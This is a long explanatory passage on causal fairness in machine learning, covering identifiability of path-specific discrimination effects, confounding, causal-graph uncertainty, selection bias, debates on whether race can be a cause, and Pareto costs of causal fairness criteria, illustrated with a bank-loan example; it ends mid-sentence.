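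The same few datasets appear throughout this research. Adult and Census-KDD come from US surveys of the mid-1990s, and Compas comes from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. Their labels record whether someone had a high income or reoffended, rather than a decision by a lender or employer. None of the datasets contains the outcomes that would have occurred without discrimination, so the experiments can show that a repair lowered a chosen measure of discrimination, but not that it restored the right labels.

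## Can pathway effects be measured from real data?

The causal repairs require knowing how much of race's effect on a decision travels along each path. In the loan example, we can calculate this because we know the equations. A real bank has only its data and an assumed causal graph. An effect is identifiable if the data and graph together determine its value. Otherwise, the bank can at best calculate a range of possible values. That range can still show whether the effect is tolerable if it lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold, such as the five percentage points that Zhang and colleagues suggest.

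### One extra arrow

If living in a favoured postcode helps people find better-paid jobs, the loan graph needs an arrow from Postcode to Income, which creates a fourth path, Race → Postcode → Income → Loan. A regulator who accepts income as a reason for refusing a loan might allow this path but forbid Race → Postcode → Loan.

To isolate the forbidden path, the bank has to imagine a disadvantaged applicant who presents the postcode she would have had in the advantaged group but keeps the income that goes with her real postcode. The calculation therefore depends on how the two postcodes are related in the same person, and nobody can observe both. Researchers call Postcode a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their testimony.

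Wu (2020), in *Achieving Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the general test. Let π be the set of paths to be measured. A variable W is a recanting witness if

1. a path from the protected attribute to W is a segment of a path in π,
2. a path from W to the decision is a segment of a path in π, and
3. another path from W to the decision is not a segment of any path in π.

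If the graph has no hidden common causes, the effect along π is identifiable in general only when no variable meets all three conditions. The direct path always satisfies this requirement because it has no intermediate variables.

The difficulty cancels out in the bank's original formula, which adds separate amounts for income and postcode, but not in the earlier variant, where a disadvantaged applicant's approval probability is 0.1, plus 0.5 if she has both a high income and a favoured postcode.

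As before, 30% of the disadvantaged group live in favoured postcodes, and 80% would if they belonged to the advantaged group. Suppose that 75% of the disadvantaged applicants in favoured postcodes have a high income, against 25% of those elsewhere. The bank approves 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 21.25% of the group. Two accounts of the missing postcodes fit this file equally well:

- Everyone now in a favoured postcode would also live in one as a member of the advantaged group, and another 50% of the group would gain one. Switching the forbidden path raises approval to 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 27.5%, an effect of 6.25 points.
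- Only 10% of the group would have a favoured postcode either way, 20% would lose theirs, and 70% would gain one. Approval rises to 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 22.5%, an effect of 1.25 points.

With a five-point threshold, the bank discriminates through postcodes on the first account but not on the second, and a million more records would not let the bank determine which account is right. The first is more natural, since few people would lose a good address by belonging to the favoured group, but the bank would be assuming this without having measured it.

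### How wide are the bounds?

Wu's simpler method of bounding such effects replaces the unknown part of the calculation with the highest and lowest approval rates that any postcode could produce. In the example, this gives a range from −11.25 to 8.75 points. The range is wider than necessary because the method ignores the fact that 80% of the advantaged group live in favoured postcodes. *PC-Fairness*, the 2019 paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, searches over all the causal models that fit the data, which here would narrow the range to between 1.25 and 6.25 points.

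Wu applied the simpler bounds to the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute. Forbidding the paths through any one of five attributes creates a recanting witness. The table shows the possible effects in percentage points, where a positive number means the effect favours men.

| Attribute considered illegitimate | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −11.4 | 36.1 |
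| Working hours | −2.7 | 7.2 |
| Occupation | −6.9 | 3.9 |
| Family relationship | −8.6 | 1.5 |
| Type of employer | −1.4 | 1.6 |

For the last three attributes, the highest possible effect is below five points, so Wu rules out indirect discrimination. This is correct for discrimination against women, but the ranges for occupation and family relationship include effects of more than five points in women's favour. The result for working hours is inconclusive, and the range for education is so wide that it is almost useless.

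### Hidden common causes

These bounds assume that no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables at once. Kruskal objected that such a factor might exist in the Berkeley case, and the data usually cannot show whether one does. Researchers therefore use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) bounds the direct, indirect and spurious effects of the standard fairness model when hidden causes may link the protected attribute with the decision, the mediators or the recorded confounders. A number Γ limits how unevenly a hidden factor can be spread between the groups. At Γ = 1, the factor is spread evenly and causes no confounding. At Γ = 2, with two groups of equal size, it can be up to a third more or less common in either group than in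 the whole population.

Even that much confounding could account for the bank's apparent direct preference. Suppose that loan officers ignore race and use the original formula's rewards for income and postcode, but also add 0.4 for applicants with a guarantor, which the file does not record. Half of the advantaged applicants and a quarter of the disadvantaged ones have a guarantor, whatever their income and postcode. Suppose this difference goes back to family history before the applicants were born, so that it counts as confounding. The approval rates in the file would match those in the original example, because guarantors would add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the advantaged group's rate and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to the disadvantaged group's. The apparent 10-point preference for the advantaged group would be entirely due to guarantors. People who know the lending business would have to judge whether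 Γ = 2 is plausible, though Schröder and colleagues also mention rules of thumb for choosing Γ from data.

Counterfactual fairness, which forbids every path, may be less fragile. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) tested it on the law-school data in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. Like the earlier Fair Add, their fair model predicts first-year grades from individual remainders, but it also removes the influence of earlier grades on the LSAT score. It assumes that the remainders are unrelated, but a hidden cause, such as private tutoring, could make them correlated.

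The researchers fixed the correlation at a chosen value, refitted the causal model, and used it to calculate the scores each student would have had if their race had been different. They then fed these scores to the original fair model and measured unfairness as the average squared change in its predictions. Unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspected that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second. Negative correlations increased unfairness less.

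A second test used the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. The researchers searched for the worst combination of three correlations up to a given limit, and the curve had a similar shape. In both tests, the fair model's unfairness score stayed below those of two ordinary models, one given all the features and the other given all except race.

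That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair model's, not by how much those predictions changed when race changed. The hidden causes in the test were also fairly harmless, because they linked the scores with one another but not with race. If all the relationships were linear, such a cause would do no harm, since the estimated remainders would still be mixtures of things that race does not affect. Estimates of effects along separate pathways are more vulnerable to the same sort of cause, as the admissions example showed with unrecorded preparation.

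Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, set no limit on the strength of hidden causes. They prove that a hidden variable with a limited number of states can stand in for any unrecorded factor. For a graph with four yes-or-no variables, 17 states are enough. Their algorithm samples thousands of models that fit the data and reports the range containing 95% of the resulting effects. These ranges are not worst-case limits, and when the data cannot determine an effect, they depend on how the algorithm chooses which models to sample.

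On Compas risk scores, the spurious effect of race was between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points, with Black defendants more likely to receive a high score. This range is narrow enough to use, mainly because the graph has no directed path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect accounts for the whole gap of 25.4 points. Plečko and Bareinboim allowed race to influence prior offences, and they attributed more than half of the smaller gap in their Compas analysis to the indirect effect.

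The ranges for age and sex are much wider. The spurious effect of age could be anywhere from −26 to 32 points, a range that Rho and colleagues consider too wide for any causal conclusion. Treating defendants over 30 as if they were younger would directly raise their chance of a high score by 3 to 45 points, so the direction of this effect is clear, but not whether it exceeds a five-point threshold. The indirect effect of sex was between −2 and 17 points, so even its direction is uncertain.

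### Different graphs, same data

Much depends on the graph, but it can't always be learned from the data, because an association between two variables doesn't show which causes the other. Among people of the same race, postcode and income may be related because living in a good postcode leads to a good job, or because well-paid people move to good postcodes. The graphs for these two explanations can produce exactly the same loan files.

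The assumed causal direction between income and postcode matters even under the bank's original formula. Suppose again that 75% of disadvantaged applicants in favoured postcodes have a high income, compared with 25% of those in other postcodes. If income determines postcode, moving a disadvantaged applicant into a favoured postcode raises her chance of a loan by 20 percentage points. If postcode determines income, the move also makes her more likely to have a high income, so her chance of a loan rises by 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

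Analysts can infer the direction of some arrows from data. If two variables are unrelated in general but become related among people with the same value of a third, then, under the usual assumptions, the arrows connecting them to the third both point into it. Discovery algorithms use patterns like this to orient some links and leave the rest without a direction. The graphs that imply the same patterns form an equivalence class. The analyst has to choose among them using other knowledge, for example that a person's age cannot depend on their later convictions.

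In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of algorithm affects conclusions about discrimination. They ran several algorithms on Compas data with only five variables: race, sex, age, prior offences and reoffending. PC and FCI produced a direct arrow from race to reoffending, but two other algorithms did not. Across the possible graphs, the total effect of race ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points, always against non-white defendants.

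The estimate of indirect discrimination was less stable. Binkytė and colleagues counted paths through age or sex as discriminatory unless they also passed through prior offences. With arrows from race to both age and sex, the estimated effect was 9.6 points against non-white defendants. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed it to 6.4 points in favour of non-white defendants. Neither direction makes much sense, since race and age do not cause each other. They probably vary together because of who lives in the county and who gets arrested there, which neither arrow represents.

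Only one of their algorithms found a direct arrow from sex to income in the Adult data. PC did not find one, although Zhang and colleagues had used PC on more attributes of the same dataset and measured a direct effect of 2.5 points.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares a causal graph drawn with an expert for 299 patients with heart failure with the graphs that four algorithms produced from the same records. The best algorithm recovered only 10 of the expert's 27 links. The table shows the estimated effects of gender on death under the expert's graph and the one found by FCI.

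| Effect of gender on death | Expert's graph | FCI's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Indirect | −4.5 points | +5.0 points |

Both effects change sign, but this is weak evidence that the choice of graph reversed them. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations exceeded 39 points, so the estimates are too imprecise to reveal much about either effect. The expert's graph also contained loops, which these algorithms do not allow, and it was based on one person's knowledge and the medical literature. A firmer finding is that every mediator except one, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, became a confounder in FCI's graph. An auditor who treats effects through mediators as discrimination and spurious effects as innocent would therefore judge most of the variables differently depending on the graph.

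### Working with an uncertain graph

One response is to audit a model under many graphs at once. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) point out that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, far too many to examine by hand. They resample the data repeatedly, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect every graph in the resulting equivalence classes. For each graph, they calculate how many of the model's predictions would change if the protected attribute changed.

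One test on artificial data calculated the share of people with an unfavourable prediction who would have received a favourable one had they been in the other group. With no background knowledge, the range for one type of model was 0% to 68%, which is too wide to support any decision. Specifying that the protected attribute comes before the other variables narrowed the range to between 50% and 71%. On the Adult data, a similar restriction changed an uncertain finding of no discrimination into a confident finding of discrimination against women.

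The Compas results have an even narrower range. Among White defendants whom a random forest predicted would not reoffend, 42% (range 41.7% to 42.3%) would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. But Valério and colleagues allowed no arrows between race, age and sex, which excluded the arrow whose direction changed the sign of Binkytė and colleagues' result. They also assumed linear relationships and no hidden causes. The range measures only how much the answer varies among the graphs they allowed, and averaging over those graphs will not reveal a mistake they all share.

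Another response is to use a method that works with a partly known causal graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022) select features that the protected attribute does not influence, even when the direction of some arrows is unknown. In a test on artificial data with ten variables, a model using all the features had an average unfairness score of 0.264. Deleting the protected attribute reduced the score only to 0.203, while their strict method reduced it to 0.079. The score stayed above zero because the algorithm had to learn the graph from the data and made mistakes. Predictions also became less accurate as unfairness fell.

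With the coarser standard fairness model, the bank could measure its direct preference without knowing whether postcode influences income or the reverse, and the recanting witness problem would not arise. But the model combines the effects through income and postcode into a single indirect effect, which would not help a regulator who allows the first and forbids the second.

Some researchers hope that language models can supply the missing knowledge. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), a framework for legal audits, notes that graphs drawn by experts are prone to error and hard to produce on a large scale, and describes combining language models with statistical discovery as promising. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, developed such a method and compared the fairness pathways in its graphs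 with those from other methods. A language model may supply the fact that convictions cannot change a person's age, but it is less likely to explain correctly why income and postcode are related in one bank's file.

### People missing from the file

Even a correct causal graph of a population can give wrong answers if the dataset covers only part of that population. People may be missing because they never applied for a loan or because the police never stopped them. This differs from the selective labels problem described earlier, where the data include the applicants but not their repayment outcomes.

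*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) explains how selection into a dataset undermines an assumption behind most causal fairness methods. These methods assume that the background variables are independent of one another and that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute. This implies that if the men in the dataset had been born female, they would on average look like the women in it. Random assignment justifies this kind of comparison in a trial, but nothing justifies it among law-school applicants, because some of the men might never have applied, or even gone to college, had they been born female.

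The loan example shows how large the error can be. Take 100 people from each group and suppose that all the advantaged people apply for a loan. In the disadvantaged group, all 40 people with a high income apply, but only half of the 60 with a low income do, because the rest expect a refusal. Among applicants, 57% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the advantaged group have a high income. Using the original formula, the bank would estimate the effect through income at 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.57), or about 1 point.

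But the disadvantaged people who applied are not typical of their group. In the loan model, a third of those with a low income, or 10 of the 30 low-income applicants, would have had a high income in the advantaged group. So 50 of the 70 disadvantaged applicants, or 71%, would have had a high income, compared with 60% of actual advantaged applicants. The true effect for these applicants is 0.4 × (0.71 − 0.57), or about 6 points. Fawkes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone manages to apply to law school despite a disability that halves their study time. This person is probably an exceptional candidate, but the usual model would treat them as an average applicant without the disability.

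They also derive a test that can sometimes prove the assumption false. For the assumption to hold, each combination of features must affect men's and women's chances of being in the file in the same proportion. Since a man's chance cannot exceed 1, the chance for a woman with any given features x must satisfy

P(in file | x, woman) ≤ P(in file | woman) / P(in file | man)

For Adult, the right-hand side is 0.475, because the file contains about half as many women as men. But the file includes everyone in the underlying census data who met fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours. For a woman who met them, the chance of inclusion was therefore 1, so the assumption fails. Passing the test would not show that the assumption is true.

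This result affects several experiments described earlier. Nabi and Shpitser, and Chiappa, estimated path-specific effects on the Adult dataset, but Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the conditions guaranteeing those effects are identifiable do not hold. They also argue that a model built to be counterfactually fair under the failed assumption is guaranteed only to satisfy demographic parity among the people in the dataset.

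A census or a random sample of the population would avoid the problem, as would knowing exactly how people came to be in the file. If the bank knew that half of the low-income disadvantaged people had not applied, it could give double weight to each one who did and recover the group's true income distribution. It could still measure its 10-point direct preference, because comparing applicants with the same race, income and postcode does not depend on how many similar people never applied. Neither the weighting nor the comparison works if people's decisions to apply depended on something that affects approval but is missing from the file.

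Fawkes and colleagues limit their formal analysis to sex, which is close to random at birth, much like treatment in a randomised trial. They leave out race because families' education, wealth and neighbourhood already differ by race when a child is born, so the comparison with a trial would fail even with data on the whole population.

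## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

Measuring discrimination as a causal effect matches how courts often describe it. Phenomenal World (2019) reports that Pearl supports the causal definition with a ruling in an employment case, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else the same. Critics doubt that this question makes sense, because so much about a person's life depends on their race. If they are right, the bank cannot divide its 28-point gap into effects of race, however good its data is.

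### No causation without manipulation

The oldest version of the objection comes from statistics. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, traces it to Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, whose slogan was "No causation without manipulation". They define the effect of a treatment on a person u as the difference between two outcomes:

effect = Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u)

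Yₜ(u) is the outcome for person u with the treatment, and Y_c(u) is the outcome for the same person without it. Nobody can observe both, but both must make sense for the treatment to count as a cause. Advice on filling in a loan application qualifies, because the same applicant could have received it or not. Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race does not qualify, because a person whose race changed would no longer be the same person. On this view, saying that race caused a refusal describes only an association between race and refusals.

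A second problem is that a person has a race from birth, before schooling, income and accent. An analyst can separate race from these later characteristics only by holding them fixed, and then no longer measures the whole effect of race.

Holland's rule requires only an experiment that is possible in principle, even if nobody could carry it out. In the blog post *Causation and Manipulation*, Greiner doubts that researchers follow even this weaker rule. Nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, though few have asked what intervention would make people smoke. The choice of intervention hardly matters, since smokers get more cancer however they came to smoke.

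For race, the choice of intervention matters a great deal. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) notes that one could imagine changing a person's appearance, how others see them, or whether their society has racial disparities at all. In the loan example, the answer depends on which of these one changes.

| Imagined change for disadvantaged applicants | Approval rate | Increase |
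|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Loan officers believe they belong to the advantaged group | 42% | 10 points |
| They have the advantaged group's incomes and postcodes | 50% | 18 points |
| Both | 60% | 28 points |

A woman who asks whether the bank discriminated against her last week probably wants to know what it would have done if her sex had been different when it made the decision, rather than from before birth. Weinberger makes this point about a thought experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. Even if that were possible, the child would lead a different life and might never apply for the same job.

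### What race consists of

Kohler-Hausmann thinks whether race can be manipulated is the wrong question. The deeper objection to treating race as a cause starts from social constructionism, the view that racial categories come from history, not biology. Slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools gave certain physical features their importance. On this view, race is a position in a society, and skin colour is a sign of it.

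*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies this view to causal graphs and distinguishes what causes a thing from what makes it up. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Similarly, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes up Catholicism, not effects of a separate thing called Catholicism. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, it would make little sense to ask what effects an otherwise unchanged Catholicism would have.

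They argue that sex works the same way. Pearl's graph of the Berkeley case has an arrow from sex to choice of department. But the fact that more men apply to study mathematics, and that people associate the subject with men, is part of what sex means in our society. For the loan graph, the argument runs as follows:

1. Dividing the effect of race among paths requires race to be distinct from postcode and income. It must also be possible to change one arrow without altering the others or what race is, a condition called modularity.
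2. Segregated housing, lower pay and the way others treat its members partly make up what it is to belong to the disadvantaged group.
3. Changing what makes up a thing changes the thing itself.
4. Race is therefore not distinct from postcode and income, and the graph is not modular.
5. The 10, 10 and 8 points are therefore not separate effects of race.

The objection also applies to path-specific effects, even though they count influence through housing and pay as well as direct preference. As a later essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, the method still changes race at the top of the diagram and traces the effect of that change down the paths.

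Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that the direct path from race or sex to a decision is discriminatory only because of the patterns that the graph shows as other paths, so nobody can judge it in isolation. If an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, that is unfair, but it is only one person's quirk. If earlobes also shaped which subjects people studied and what others expected of them, the same rejection would be discrimination.

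The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which neither paper fully defends. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a systematic defence of constructionism to others, and Kohler-Hausmann does not specify which social facts make up race. Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether an applicant's income is part of race or a result of it.

The premise is also about societies, and it need not hold for every individual a bank assesses. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic may skip Mass. Likewise, 30% of the disadvantaged group live in favoured postcodes. The bank approves them 10 percentage points less often than advantaged neighbours with the same income, and that comparison holds whatever race consists of.

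The argument is a more serious problem for predictions about a changed society. Suppose the city's neighbourhoods became fully integrated. The loan graph implies that the gap would fall from 28 points to 18. But if loan officers prefer the advantaged group because they associate the other group with poor districts, their preference might fade too, leaving a gap of 8 points. A defender of causal models could correct the forecast by adding an arrow from segregation to the officers' attitudes. Critics could still deny that the 10 points due to the officers' preference were an effect of race alone.

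Counterfactual fairness is more open to this objection, because it asks what would have happened to a particular person in another group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) quotes the requirement that anyone who asks this must first specify what the social categories are and what a different version of the person would be. Kasirzadeh and Smart's *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) offers principles for making such assumptions explicit. In the loan model, changing the low-income applicant's race while keeping her random draws the same raises her chance of approval from 10% to 48%. The draws fix her income rank within her group. Anyone using the model has to explain why that rank would stay the same, rather than her education or her actual wage.

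### Changing what the employer sees

The most widely accepted reply is to intervene on the decision-maker instead of the applicant. According to Kohler-Hausmann, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the treatment should be the decision-maker's perception of race. An employer's belief about whether an applicant is Black or White can change while the applicant stays the same. This also solves the timing problem, because everything that happened before the employer formed the belief counts as background.

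In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name typical of White Americans, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, or of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the assignment was random, differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain the gap.

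Other researchers test for discrimination in person rather than on paper. For a study of car sales, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman chose testers of similar age, education and attractiveness, dressed them alike and gave them a bargaining script. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many regard such studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and that causal fairness criteria rely on the same idea of discrimination.

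This reply works only for the direct effect. In the loan example, it covers the 10 points that depend on what the officers believe about an applicant's race, but not the 18 points that pass through income and postcode, and therefore not the total. Greiner and Rubin accept this limit, writing that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

The timing of the perception also matters. In a 2015 case about traffic stops in North Carolina, the judge faulted the government's expert for not accounting for drivers' behaviour towards the police. Kohler-Hausmann replies that what officers learn or record after a stop may already reflect their perception of the driver's ethnicity. Holding that information fixed could hide part of the effect.

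For training data, the perception that matters is usually that of the people who produced the labels. An auditor who tested the race-blind loan model by changing the race entry would find no effect and would miss the officers' preference that remains in the model.

### What does an employer perceive?

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they isolate race, because identical credentials can mean different things to an employer when the applicants' races differ. Many American cities have segregated and unequal schools, so an employer may value a high-school diploma less when a Black applicant holds it. A researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly White school, but the employer might then make other assumptions. On this view, the results are convincing because most people make the moral judgement that applicants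 with these credentials deserve equal treatment.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that if perceiving someone as Black includes forming beliefs about their wealth or criminal record, those beliefs are part of the treatment, and a researcher who wants its full effect must let them vary. If the beliefs are separate, the researcher should hold them fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find it implausible that the beliefs are separate, yet many studies adjust for as many such factors as possible and call what remains the effect of race. They conclude that researchers who do this are relying on an unstated view of which influences are unjust.

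Suppose the loan officers' 10-point preference came entirely from assuming that disadvantaged applicants have no guarantor. If an experimenter added a guarantor to every application, the difference would vanish. From the same result, one reader might conclude that the officers had no racial bias, and another that they had judged people by a racial stereotype whenever the application didn't mention a guarantor. The experiment would still show why the officers treated the groups differently and what might stop them.

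### Race as a bundle of parts

In a 2016 proposal that both Kohler-Hausmann and Weinberger discuss, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks". Some parts of it, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, can change even if race as a whole cannot. Each experiment then measures the effect of one part.

This approach recovers parts of the direct and indirect effects. Changing a name tests part of the direct path, and a programme that helped disadvantaged families move would test the path through the postcode. According to Kohler-Hausmann, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggest something similar for whole populations, asking what inequality would remain if Black people had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood circumstances as White people. For the bank, giving disadvantaged applicants the other group's incomes and postcodes would close 18 points of the gap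 and leave 10, and interpreting those figures doesn't require imagining a change of race.

The drawback is that the 18 points then count as an effect of incomes and postcodes, not of race. The total effect is harder to recover because the separate effects of income and postcode may not add up to it, as when the bank rewarded the two only in combination.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that Sen and Wasow's metaphor of race as a bundle of sticks implies that removing one stick leaves the others unchanged, though race might mean something quite different in a society with equal neighbourhoods. Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow do not explain what makes something a stick. A name on a résumé matters because the employer infers the applicant's race from it, so it is a proxy for race rather than a part of it.

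### Causes that nobody can change

Pearl rejects Holland's rule altogether. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, he holds that a variable can be a cause even if we cannot carry out an intervention on it, such as do(Race = x). If he is right, the direct, indirect and total effects all remain meaningful.

Pearl's definition answers Holland better than it answers the constructionists. Calculating the effects of race requires the other equations to stay the same when race changes, an assumption called modularity, which the constructionists reject. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare the intervention to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and asking how the water now behaves, when what remains is a hydroxide ion. Pearl's definition shows how to compute an effect once one accepts the graph, but not whether the graph describes race correctly.

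Weinberger explains why changing a name can test for racial discrimination, without taking a position on whether causes must be open to manipulation. The explanation uses three variables: a category C, a signal S that normally tracks it, and an outcome Y. The experimenter gives S the value it would have had if C had been different. Nobody can turn a forged painting into an original, for instance, but a researcher could tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see how much less they offer. The test shows that authenticity affects price without changing the painting.

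People have to recognise the signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names using birth records and a survey, and left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not reliably identify them as Black names. Weinberger argues that none of this conflicts with constructionism. A social category can be more than the signs people recognise it by, and changing those signs can still reveal how people treat its members.

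This defence, too, works mainly for the direct effect, and only where the researcher can list the signals. Weinberger illustrates how it can fail with a play based on a 2016 US presidential debate, in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. This does not show that voters ignored Clinton's sex, because people read a smile differently on a man. The actor could have smiled less, but then almost any gesture might need changing, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of sex. A loan application has far fewer signals than a debate, so the bank's case is closer to the résumé experiment.

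### Repairs that leave race as it is

Some data repairs do not need race to be a cause. Equalising approval rates at each income level, for example, only requires comparing real applicants, without estimating what they would have been like in another group. Fair data adaptation has to estimate this, because it gives disadvantaged applicants the postcodes they would supposedly have had as members of the advantaged group.

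The constructionist objection still applies to the simpler repair, because that repair treats income as an admissible attribute. If unequal pay is part of what race is, the bank cannot call its use of income race-neutral, and the remaining 8-point gap needs a moral defence, which cannot be derived from the causal graph.

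## Do causally fair decision rules leave people better off?

A college or bank that adopts a causal criterion probably hopes to help people whom discrimination has held back, but *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel, 2022) argues that the criterion may harm them. Almost every rule that meets such a criterion gives worse results than some other rule the institution could have used.

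"Worse" here means Pareto dominated. One rule Pareto dominates another if every stakeholder finds it at least as good and at least one prefers it, and the dominance is strong if they all prefer it. Suppose the bank in the loan example lends to 460 of its 1,000 applicants by lottery, so that each group can expect 230 loans. If 90% of people with high incomes repay and 60% of people with low incomes do, the bank can expect 345 repaid loans. The bank could instead approve all 200 disadvantaged applicants with high incomes, 31 of those with low incomes, and 229 advantaged applicants with high incomes. The disadvantaged group would then get 231 loans, and the bank could expect about 405 repaid loans. Anyone who wants more repayment, more loans for the disadvantaged group, or both would prefer the second rule.

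The stakeholders in this argument judge a rule by its totals, but the applicants themselves might not prefer the second rule. The lottery gives everyone a 46% chance, whereas the second rule gives low-income applicants about a 10% chance if they are in the disadvantaged group and no chance if they are in the advantaged group.

### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated college that has 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target racial group that has had fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect both how well prepared applicants are and how they score on a test, but the admissions committee sees only race and test score. Each decision-maker values an applicant as

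value = P(graduates if admitted) + λ (if the applicant belongs to the target group)

where λ is zero or more and expresses how much that person cares about diversity.

Two of the five criteria tested, counterfactual fairness and a path-specific version of it, limit the effect of race on decisions. The path-specific version forbids only the effect that runs from race through opportunities to the test score. The other three criteria concern what would happen to applicants if the college admitted or rejected them. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

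For each criterion, the researchers computed the rule with the highest total value, setting λ at 1/4. In every case, another rule would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group.

The two criteria that limit the effect of race did especially badly. To satisfy either, the college had to admit applicants by lottery, giving each a 50% chance whatever their score. Admitting the higher-scoring half of each group instead would have given the target group just as many places and produced more graduates. If the college had then slightly lowered the target group's cut-off and raised the other group's, the target group would have had more places than under the lottery, and there would still have been more graduates.

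### Why counterfactual fairness can force a lottery

Counterfactual fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance that people with the same record would have had if they belonged to the other group. Suppose there are only two test scores, high and low, and high scorers in group A have the highest chance of admission, 80%.

1. If their race had been different, 70% of these applicants would still have scored high and 30% would have scored low. The criterion therefore requires 0.7 × (chance of high scorers in B) + 0.3 × (chance of low scorers in B) = 80%.
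2. Nobody's chance exceeds 80%, so this average can reach 80% only if high and low scorers in B both have a chance of exactly 80%.
3. Low scorers in A would have had an 80% chance in group B whatever they scored there, so the criterion gives them 80% too.

Everyone now has the same chance, and a college with places for half of its applicants has to set it at 50%.

This argument assumes that a change of race could turn any score into any other. The loan model is more restrictive, because nobody with a high income in the disadvantaged group would have had a low one in the advantaged group. The result is a lottery all the same. Consider a bank that uses only race and income:

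- Disadvantaged applicants with high incomes would all have had high incomes in the advantaged group, so high earners in both groups must have the same chance, h.
- Advantaged applicants with low incomes would all have had low incomes in the disadvantaged group, so low earners in both groups must have the same chance, l.
- A third of disadvantaged applicants with low incomes would have had high incomes in the advantaged group, so l = h/3 + 2l/3, which means that l = h.

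Adding postcodes does not help the bank, and adding a variable that race does not influence would help only in an odd way. For example, if the college also recorded age, and age was unrelated to race, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

### When there is no lottery

The result does not hold if race shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose belonging to the target group lowers each applicant's score by exactly five points. A college could then admit target-group applicants who score at least 60 and others who score at least 65, and nobody's admission would depend on their race. The Fair Add model for law-school grades relies on this kind of assumption. With normally distributed scores, exact counterfactual fairness would require a lottery whenever the scores a person would have in each group are positively but not perfectly correlated. Nilforoshan and colleagues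 expect constant shifts to be rare, because the effect of race on scores probably varies from person to person.

When each person has only one possible counterfactual, as with a constant shift, fairness costs much less. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that the most accurate fair prediction is then an average of two ordinary ones: the prediction for the person as they are and the prediction for their counterfactual self, weighted by the sizes of the groups. For squared error, the cost is

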